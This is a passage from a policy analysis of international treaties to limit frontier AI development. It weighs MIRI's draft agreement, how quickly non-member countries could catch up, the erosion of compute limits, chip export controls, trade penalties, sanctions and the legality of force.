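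Anyone who thinks that catastrophe means human extinction would probably put C far above every number in the table. The model therefore implies that governments race because their leaders doubt the danger. Roussel and colleagues accept that perception is what counts, and they argue that alarm is growing, citing among other evidence a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. A poll of the public is weak evidence of what leaders think, and the American president has called AI risks a hoax. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

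For the question of membership, the main omission is a third country. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a moratorium harder to sustain, but they leave that game for later work. Their formulas still allow a rough guess if we treat a club of two as a single leader and an outsider as a laggard that races, which is the case in the second row of the table. A club that is almost certain to stay ahead will pause at any positive C, and one with an 88% chance will pause if C is at least 1.4. Once the outsider has caught up, the club needs a C of 8.9. The members' reason to hold back weakens as the outsider catches up. This estimate is generous to the club because it ignores any mistrust between the two members.

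The model also makes moratoriums look better by assuming that a country that pauses can still win. Its "pause" is therefore more like slow, careful development than the halt MIRI wants. If the members really stopped for decades, an outsider that kept working would eventually win.

### Does a stricter treaty lose members?

The case for a club often relies on a supposed trade-off between depth and breadth. A treaty is deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the best-known argument for the trade-off in 1996. They argued that governments mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little, and that deeper ones create more temptation to cheat and so need stronger enforcement. One of their examples is a plan to protect the Mediterranean, where pollution got worse after the plan won consensus by dropping any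 meaningful limit on dumping waste.

Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off between wide membership and strict limits depends on every member having to adopt the same policy. Suppose the strictest limits that three countries would accept on training runs are 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. A single limit would have to be 10²⁶ for all three to accept it. If each may have its own limit, the third country can join without loosening anyone else's. Separate limits work well for many problems, but here they would not make the first two countries much safer, because a dangerous model trained under the loosest limit threatens everybody. Gilligan's point is more useful for countries with no frontier developers, which could join on lighter terms.

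Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the trade-off on 211 environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They compared the number of ratifications each had received by 2006, adjusting for how many years it had been open. Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30% fewer ratifications than similar treaties without them. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no statistically significant difference. Treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had 29% more ratifications. Those that provided aid for developing countries had about seven and a half times as many, by far the largest difference.

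So the trade-off shows up for targets but not for inspection, which is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty because it would need both. It also suggests that a treaty could use aid to win back members it lost through strict limits. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined strict targets, monitoring, enforcement and a fund for poorer countries, and 164 countries had ratified it by 2006.

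This evidence has several limits. Bernauer and colleagues warn that the enforcement provisions in the treaties they studied may have been too weak to deter states from joining. The hardest problems may never have produced a treaty, in which case the sample leaves them out. Drafters who want many members are also more likely to offer aid, so some of the apparent effect of aid may come from the drafters' aims. Since every treaty in the sample was open to all states, the study cannot show whether a closed group of two or five would have agreed to more.

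The effect of aid was strongest among the poorest countries, which are the least likely to train a frontier model soon. Aid could help a core group add members without relaxing its limits, but the study gives little evidence on how to win over a rich country with its own AI industry. Treaties that required unanimous decisions attracted no more members than others, so countries do not seem to insist on a veto. It is unclear whether they would accept control by just two governments.

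### The groupings of late 2026

Only one of the new AI groupings includes both leading states. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). VOA found in mid-November that the mechanism for warning of serious incidents was not yet working and that senior officials were still contacting each other directly.

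Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries, which covered only nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not explain how either side would check compliance. Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. Xi's public remarks were more general, calling for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami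 in mid-December.

The two governments have carried out parts of the first of MIRI's five stages and agreed on part of the second, though that part does not work yet. They do not appear to have promised to warn each other before large training runs. The arrangement leaves out every other government, including those of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose companies make the chips or the equipment used to make them.

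The San Francisco Declaration brings in some of these suppliers. The United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates a few days before the Shenzhen meeting. The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains need. China did not sign, and neither did Taiwan or the Netherlands, although Taiwan's TSMC and the Netherlands' ASML are the hardest companies in the supply chain to replace. The declaration protects the members' AI industries and does not limit what they build.

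China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has the most members of the three. 29 countries signed its founding agreement, apparently not including the United States. It could help China win support among developing countries for an agreement. But it could not restrain frontier AI development without the United States, which hosts most of the world's leading developers, no matter how many other countries joined.

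### Would a club provoke a rival club?

The dates do not fit very well with the claim, made by opponents of clubs, that the coexistence of American and Chinese groupings proves one exclusive group leads to another. China proposed its organisation in July 2025, five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, the supply-chain partnership behind the San Francisco Declaration. Older American controls on chip sales may have encouraged China, but its leaders also had their own reasons to want an organisation based in Shanghai. Trump and Xi still met four days after the declaration. New American rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, announced on 16 November, caused more immediate strain, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond.

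The danger of a rival club is greatest when the first club excludes a frontier state. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in AI and then share the benefits with a growing number of supporting countries. China would have the motive and the means to build a rival coalition. If the United States and China both belonged to the club, no frontier leader would be left outside to organise a rival.

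Nuclear exporters offer a precedent. After India's 1974 test, seven countries, among them the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on rules for selling nuclear technology. The group they formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, now has 48 members, including China. Many developing countries resented it as a cartel, but they never formed a competing group. The group failed to stop one network, run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

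An AI club of two would face the same kind of problem. Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states have money, skilled people or cheap energy, and they might pool them if Washington and Beijing claimed the right to decide for everyone. Even without a rival club, one resentful country could undermine an AI treaty. India refused to join the NPT largely because the NPT permanently limited nuclear weapons to a few countries, and India later built its own. MIRI's draft avoids part of this complaint, since its limits on training apply to the United States and China too, but a permanent two-member council would still give those two countries authority over the other parties. If the founders published the conditions on which another country could win a seat, they would give up some control, but a country like India would have a reason to work towards one.

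## How soon a country outside the agreement could become dangerous

A small club is most useful if outsiders need many years to become dangerous, as in the example of five invented states. MIRI's researchers expect the next developer to need only a couple of years. The evidence on whether they are right comes from counts of chips, tests of published AI models and a few mathematical models. Most of it is about China, because little frontier work happens outside the United States and China.

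### Where the chips and developers are

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. If Epoch's shares hold for that total, about three million H100-equivalents are outside the United States and China.

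A training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations needs only about a thousand H100s for a month, so three million is far more than one run needs. But those chips are spread across many countries, and American companies probably own many of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Which country ranks third depends on the measure. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects that the United States will have 35.3 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2030, with China second at 2.5 and Britain third at 1.4. The projection covers only sites its researchers could identify, so it may miss some in China. Britain would have about one twenty-fifth of the American capacity, but still more than a single very large training site uses.

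South Korea ranks third by number of notable models. Stanford HAI, using a list that Epoch AI's staff compile by hand, counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Few of these were at the frontier. Epoch AI reports that every model to take the lead on its general index of ability since 2023 has been American. The author Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

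Chip production is the most concentrated of all, and TSMC's US expansion began operating only in 2025. China has tried hard to make its own chips, yet Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. A country starting now would do worse. For the next several years, an outsider would have to train AI on chips it had bought, smuggled or already owned.

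AI talent is spreading out a little. Stanford HAI reports that the United States still has the most AI researchers and developers, but that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

### What the lag estimates measure

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

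Epoch's most quoted figure compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep them private. It does not compare countries. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by four months on average, or eight points on the index.

Four months may be too short. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points equal about seven months of progress. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests. Some of that difference could come from outside services that run open models badly.

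*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only skill at cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so it may have slightly underrated them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

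More recent evidence does not show the gap closing further. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

None of these figures measures the lag for South Korea, Britain or France. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data are Chinese, so the open-weight lag largely measures how far Chinese companies trail American ones. It also shows how soon any other country can use a model of a given ability, because any country can download the models Chinese companies publish. But a treaty that bound China could stop those companies from publishing stronger models. Countries outside the treaty would keep the models they already had but would have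 to make further progress themselves, and a country that has only downloaded models may be years behind at building them.

MIRI's "couple of years" is the only estimate here for the country after China, and it is a judgement. MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company would take six months to catch up with a paused United States has better support, since it is close to Epoch's seven-month average lag. But even that estimate assumes that catching up with a stationary leader takes as long as the lag behind a moving one.

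### From a lag to a date

A lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If a country is twelve months behind and progresses as fast as the leader, it will still be twelve months behind in ten years. Once the leader stops, the follower begins to close the gap, and the time this takes depends on how fast it can progress without a leader to learn from.

Suppose the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year and a country outside the agreement is 14 points, or twelve months, behind. If it keeps improving by 14 points a year after the leaders stop, it reaches their level in a year. If half of that improvement came from reading the leaders' papers and copying their products, and it can no longer do either, it needs two years.

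A treaty is meant to keep models below some dangerous level, which may be above or below where the leaders stopped. If it is 28 points above, the outsider has 42 points to cover, which takes three years at full speed or six at half speed. If the leaders passed it six months before they stopped, the outsider needs only six months at full speed or a year at half speed. Epoch's index does not measure danger, so the points only illustrate the arithmetic. For cyberattacks, the leaders may already have passed levels that worry governments. For superintelligence, the level is presumably well above today's models, but nobody knows how far.

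MIRI's estimate of a couple of years therefore covers only the time an outsider would need to catch up to the point where the club stopped. Building superintelligence might take the outsider considerably longer, or hardly any longer if today's models are already close to it.

### How a compute limit wears out

A limit on training operations, like the one in MIRI's draft, gives less protection as methods improve, because developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. In Epoch's data, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train each of two models, R1 of May 2025, which scored 142, and V3.2 of December 2025, which scored 146. The margins of error overlap, but the rise is more than half of what the frontier as a whole gains in six months.

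Suppose a dangerous ability needs M times as much computing power as the limit allows, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it has fallen by a factor of rᵗ, so the margin is gone when rᵗ = M, or

t = log M / log r.

If the margin is tenfold and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, t = 1 / 0.477, or 2.1 years. The last column of the table shows how many H100s a project would need two years from now if it needs 100,000 for a month today.

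| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halves every | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 11,000 |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 2,800 |
| 16 times | 3 months | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 400 |

MIRI's researchers cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a similar estimate, with the requirement halving about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Its plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, which means a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. A sixfold yearly fall is just beyond the fast end of that range, so it is a reasonable cautious assumption but a poor central guess.

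The sixteenfold figure is best treated as a stress test, though some comparisons look faster still. In Epoch's data, the American company Anthropic used an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and three months later DeepSeek's R1 reached the same score with about an eighth as many. But Anthropic had no particular reason to reach that score with as little computation as possible, and later developers can train on the answers of earlier models. Such comparisons therefore probably reflect how quickly a follower can imitate, as well as how quickly methods improve. Imitation matters most for an outsider trying to reach a halted frontier, so the faster rates deserve some weight up to that point, but not beyond it, where there is nothing to imitate.

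Researchers measured all of these rates while the leading companies were working at full speed and running huge numbers of experiments. If a treaty stopped that research, methods would probably improve more slowly everywhere. AI systems that do research themselves could speed up progress.

An outsider that keeps buying chips would close the gap faster, because its computing power would grow while the requirement fell. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If an outsider's stock grew at that rate while the requirement fell threefold a year, the gap would shrink almost tenfold each year. A country with a hundredth of the computing power it needed would then have enough in about two years, compared with more than four if its stock stayed constant. An outsider's access to chips matters about as much as the improvement in methods, at least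 if the requirement falls threefold a year.

### Published weights, theft and stocks of chips

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Running them can also be cheap. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. In 2025 Epoch found that models that fit on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

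When the danger comes from using a model, as with cyberattacks, a country outside the treaty needs only months and almost no industry to become dangerous. A treaty could stop its members from releasing new models, but each model whose weights are published before it takes effect permanently raises outsiders' starting point. Supporters of a small club could cite this as a reason to sign quickly rather than wait for more members. Published weights help much less with building a model beyond the frontier, which still takes chips and research staff. Even there, a strong published model can assist the researchers and save them some of the early training.

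A country outside the agreement could catch up with the paused leaders in one step by stealing their best model's weights. A 2024 study by RAND, an American policy research organisation, concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states would need far more investment in security. A pause also gives spies years to steal the same models. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, using a design that spies at Los Alamos had passed on, but it still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium. A government that stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

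For a country that wants to train its own model, the chips are the harder part, and members might not know how many it had. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China up to the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. The gap between the low and high estimates is 1.3 million chips, enough for a dozen projects of 100,000 chips each. A smaller country would find it harder to hide purchases on that scale, but it would need fewer chips. Partly for this reason, MIRI's draft requires monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, but that rule does not bind countries outside the agreement.

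A country that already has the chips can move fast. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries, and an outsider well behind them that acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned site of about a gigawatt will take twelve. The members might have six to eighteen months from the start of building until the outsider finishes the training run. The lower end assumes a very experienced builder, which most outsiders do not have.

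### The shrinking time to respond

Even between two countries that both keep a pause, the time available to catch a cheat gets shorter. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning methods that spread to it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is strong when the gap is wide and fades as the follower gets close. If the follower's own research proceeds at a steady speed, a leader that halts stays ahead for

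T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With a lag of six months and u = 3.9, T is twelve months. Gan took both the lag and the twelve months from judgements by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, and worked backwards. The twelve months are therefore an input to the model. What it adds is the reason why catching up takes longer than the lag, and what happens next.

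During the pause both countries stop improving their models, but their stocks of chips keep doubling every six months. The gap in ability stays the same, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats could close it. A follower that secretly resumed work on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two.

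Inspectors would have to find violations sooner and sooner, which costs more. Gan assumes that each government will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the pause. In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months and the agreement ends. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the price prevents any agreement. If chip stocks double every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts 10.9 months.

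These dates are very uncertain. As Gan acknowledges, no evidence supports the values the paper assumes governments place on survival and on winning. The paper's standard for deterrence is also low. At the start, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, because at that level cheating is no better than complying on average. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Gan also treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself, although in the same example the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the most advanced level first.

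The model has only two countries, and both sign the agreement. An outsider has not accepted inspections, does not share their cost and has no need to hide, so the part of the model about monitoring does not apply to it. The members would probably see an open project coming and would have to decide how to respond. Gan does not discuss whether a third country's progress would make the two members end their pause, though the formulas of Roussel and colleagues suggest it might.

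The paper's closest case to a country outside the agreement is a follower that keeps racing while the leader pauses alone for twelve months. Under very pessimistic starting assumptions, the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, but only if whichever country finishes first can then end the danger from the other. If the follower's work continues to the end, the pause cuts the chance only from 99% to 94%. The leader can avoid being overtaken by slowing down instead of stopping. In the example, it needs to put only about 0.85% of its computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is then 72%, most of it from the follower.

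Gan's equations for catching up do apply to a country outside the agreement, because they don't depend on who has signed. Suppose an outsider is 24 months behind and has one twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power, about the ratio projected for Britain and the United States in 2030. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so this outsider works at a fifth of the leader's speed. If it got no help from the leader's methods and its stock of chips doubled every six months, then by the equations it would reach the halted frontier in about 27 months, close to MIRI's guess. If its stock of chips never grew, it would take about 65 months.

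## Whether a club can restrain or recruit the countries outside it

A treaty between the United States and China protects people only until another country catches up, unless its members can slow other countries down or persuade them to join. Members can try trade restrictions, offers of technology, export controls, sanctions and, in the extreme case, military force. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from environmental and nuclear treaties, whose holdouts often had quite different aims from those an AI holdout would have.

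### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, ozone-damaging gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 also restricted members' trade with countries outside the treaty. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from those countries, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members later stopped importing refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products from nonmembers if they contained CFCs.

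Members had a selfish reason to carry out this threat, which made it believable. Without the ban, their chemical companies would have lost business to factories in countries with no limits, and the ozone layer would have been no better off. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the ban also hurt outsiders more as more countries joined the treaty, until staying out made little sense.

Membership in the Montreal Protocol rose from about 30 at the start of 1989 to about 150 by the end of 1995, and in 2009 the protocol became one of the first two treaties that every UN member had ratified. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electronics, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, but it cut its CFC use anyway, partly to protect its exports.

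Countries had other reasons to join besides the ban. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and substitutes were being developed. China and India would not join without financial help. In 1990 the members set up a fund of $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because the ban and the fund were introduced so close together, nobody can say with much confidence how many countries either would have brought in alone.

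Giving up CFCs also cost little once substitutes existed. A government that hopes to gain great wealth or military power from AI would give up far more by limiting it.

### Tariffs and the climate club

William Nordhaus, an American economist, proposed in 2015 that countries willing to cut emissions should form a climate club. Members would keep their domestic carbon prices at or above an agreed target and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus thought a tariff based on each product's carbon emissions would be complicated and too weak to persuade governments to join.

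He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with target prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that made more than minimal cuts held together. At the lower target prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all regions, but at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring in all of them. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2018) summarises the finding as showing that tariffs can produce full cooperation, produce partial cooperation or not help at all, depending on the tariff and on how much damage carbon does.

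Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, because countries would first change trade law to forbid it. That assumption is generous, since China responded to American tariffs with its own in 2018 and again in 2025.

The choice facing an outsider can be written as a simple condition. It joins if

c ≤ b + τX,

where c is the yearly cost of obeying the treaty's limits, b is what the country gains each year from the safety its own restraint provides, τ is the tariff and X is the value of its exports to the club. (This treats exporters as paying the whole tariff, which overstates the loss if they can sell elsewhere.) Suppose X is 10% of national income. A 5% tariff then costs the country about 0.5% of its income a year. A country with no frontier developers gives up almost nothing by joining, so it joins. A government that expects AI to make the country a tenth richer, or to protect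 it from invasion, stays out.

A tariff would therefore recruit mostly countries that pose little danger today. Recruiting them could still be useful, because it would leave fewer places for a banned project to move to.

### Experiments on tipping and linkage

The penalty for staying out of a club grows as more countries join. Suppose that each of ten similar countries, if it stayed out, would lose 0.1% of its income for every member that taxed its goods. Suppose also that obeying the treaty would cost each country a net 0.45% of its income, after counting the benefit of its own restraint. Each would want to join if at least five others did, and otherwise to stay out. Either all ten join or none does, depending on what each expects the others to do. Economists call this a tipping game.

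Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether groups would choose a tipping game over a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. Each group had a fixed membership and played for a set number of periods. The prisoner's dilemma offered the best possible result if everyone contributed, but gave selfish players no reason to do so. The tipping game offered only a second-best result, but a group that reached it could stay there because nobody gained by dropping out.

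In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, many groups kept choosing the prisoner's dilemma, and those that eventually switched to the tipping game did better than those that never switched. Governments may choose better than these groups because they have economists and lawyers to advise them. But the Paris climate agreement, which has demanding goals and no penalty for outsiders, looks like the same mistake.

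Who imposes the penalty also matters. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022) compares two ways of making trade depend on contributions to a global public good. Players either decide individually, without being able to commit, or decide through a binding agreement. The paper's theory predicts that individual decisions create at best a coordination game, in which players cannot be relied on to reach the good outcome.

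A country that stops buying from a holdout on its own loses trade and barely hurts the holdout. Thirty countries acting together would hurt it, but each needs to know that the others will act. The Montreal Protocol solved this by requiring all members to apply its trade ban. MIRI's draft does the same for chips, but leaves broader trade sanctions to each party or to a call from its council.

### Certificates, chips and access to models

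Robert Trager and colleagues adapted the club to AI in 2023. They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than individual companies, by checking whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

The nearest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, a body of about 40 members that publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing faster than others, largely because banks became wary of dealing with them. Her result shows that outside pressure can change a country's laws, but it is weaker evidence that pressure changes the country's conduct, because passing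 a law is easier than enforcing it.

The import ban would be hard to enforce because customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator but cannot tell whether an engineer designed it with an uncertified model. The Montreal Protocol's members had the same problem with products made using CFCs but not containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that banning imports of them would not be practical. A ban on AI services sold directly from an uncertified country would be easier to enforce.

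Withholding chips is simpler, because members would control what outsiders want. Under Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members may normally buy AI chips from one another, but sales outside the treaty are denied by default. The draft presents access to chips as a reason to join. It is stricter about the machines that make chips, which even a member could buy only if the whole Executive Council agreed. Chips are useful for a few years, but a factory could keep supplying a country long after it had left the treaty.

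There is some evidence that the offer works. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it a few months later. But G42 only had to change suppliers, not stop building more capable models.

The MIRI draft also weakens the incentive to join, because an outsider could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centre. An outsider that can rent what it needs has little reason to accept inspections at home. Renting does give the club more control than selling chips, since a member can cut off a customer's access but cannot easily recover a chip it has sold. The researchers note that members could also stop renting to outsiders, or even cut them off from AI models altogether.

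A vote might persuade some countries more than chips would. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same rules on outsiders but a different governing body. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries that the others elect, and most decisions need only a majority. A country such as India could win a seat but would have to be re-elected every two years, while Britain and France would have permanent seats. The United States and China could be outvoted.

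### Cutting off the supply

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to hold back China by controlling chip exports, without a treaty. It has had to keep extending the controls because buyers found ways around them. A year after the first rules, it extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

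Chinese companies could still use chips abroad without owning them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there rented computing power to China. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company from China, Macau or any other listed country more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them out in this way. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes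 License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, and suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers come from the listed countries.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, that many H100s would take about 39 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit MIRI proposes. The rule may keep Chinese companies from renting enough chips to train a frontier model, but to stop runs of the size MIRI would ban, a treaty would need a lower limit or a way to check what customers were doing.

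BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), to the United Arab Emirates. The Commerce Department could penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. So one government can influence data centres in other countries without their agreement, at least while those countries want American chips.

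Whether the controls will last is much less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power, and had asked Congress for wider authority. A court might therefore strike down the remote-access rule. Governments also trade controls away. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, the United States suspended for a year a rule covering companies owned by firms on its blacklist (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). The November 2026 rule also formally scrapped a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

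A treaty would make such reversals harder, but it would have to include the suppliers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate the fast memory those chips need. The memory makers are mainly South Korean and American. Keeping chips from outsiders is therefore also a weakest-link problem, but one that involves perhaps six governments instead of 190. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, despite a Western embargo that both countries had joined.

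Supplier states may dislike being used as a choke point. When the American-led Pax Silica partnership began in December 2025, the State Department said it aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", according to VOA. The term means reliance on suppliers that can use their position to apply pressure. An embargo on countries outside an AI treaty would exploit that kind of reliance.

Gan's equations imply that an outsider two years behind, with one twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power, would take about three years longer to reach a halted frontier if its chip stock stayed fixed than if the stock doubled every six months. A perfect chip embargo could therefore delay the outsider by about three years, or longer if old chips failed and could not be replaced. Smuggling and renting chips would shorten the delay.

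### Sanctions and force

Economic sanctions are the usual next step. In the best-known survey, the economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted about a third of twentieth-century sanctions episodes as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition of their list and accepted only five of 40 claimed successes, mostly because force or the threat of it had decided the others. Both counts leave out threats that worked before anyone imposed sanctions, so they probably understate what sanctions can do.

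Sanctions have sometimes persuaded governments to limit their nuclear programmes. Iran accepted limits in 2015 in return for sanctions relief. But North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has kept building weapons.

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a country that is building superintelligence or is about to, whether or not that country has joined. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members must try other measures first unless there is no time, limit harm to civilians, and publish what they are targeting and what would make them stop. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. Most treaties leave such threats unspoken, but the researchers wrote this one down because they think a clear threat deters better and clear conditions make abuse less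 likely.

The United Nations Charter is a serious obstacle to using force against non-members. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, while Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that self-defence may have to come before an attack, because superintelligence could develop so quickly and do so much harm. Some governments and lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is far removed from an armed attack. Members can promise not to retaliate against each other, but they cannot give up the rights of a country that never joined. If the treaty conflicts with the Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail under Article 103.

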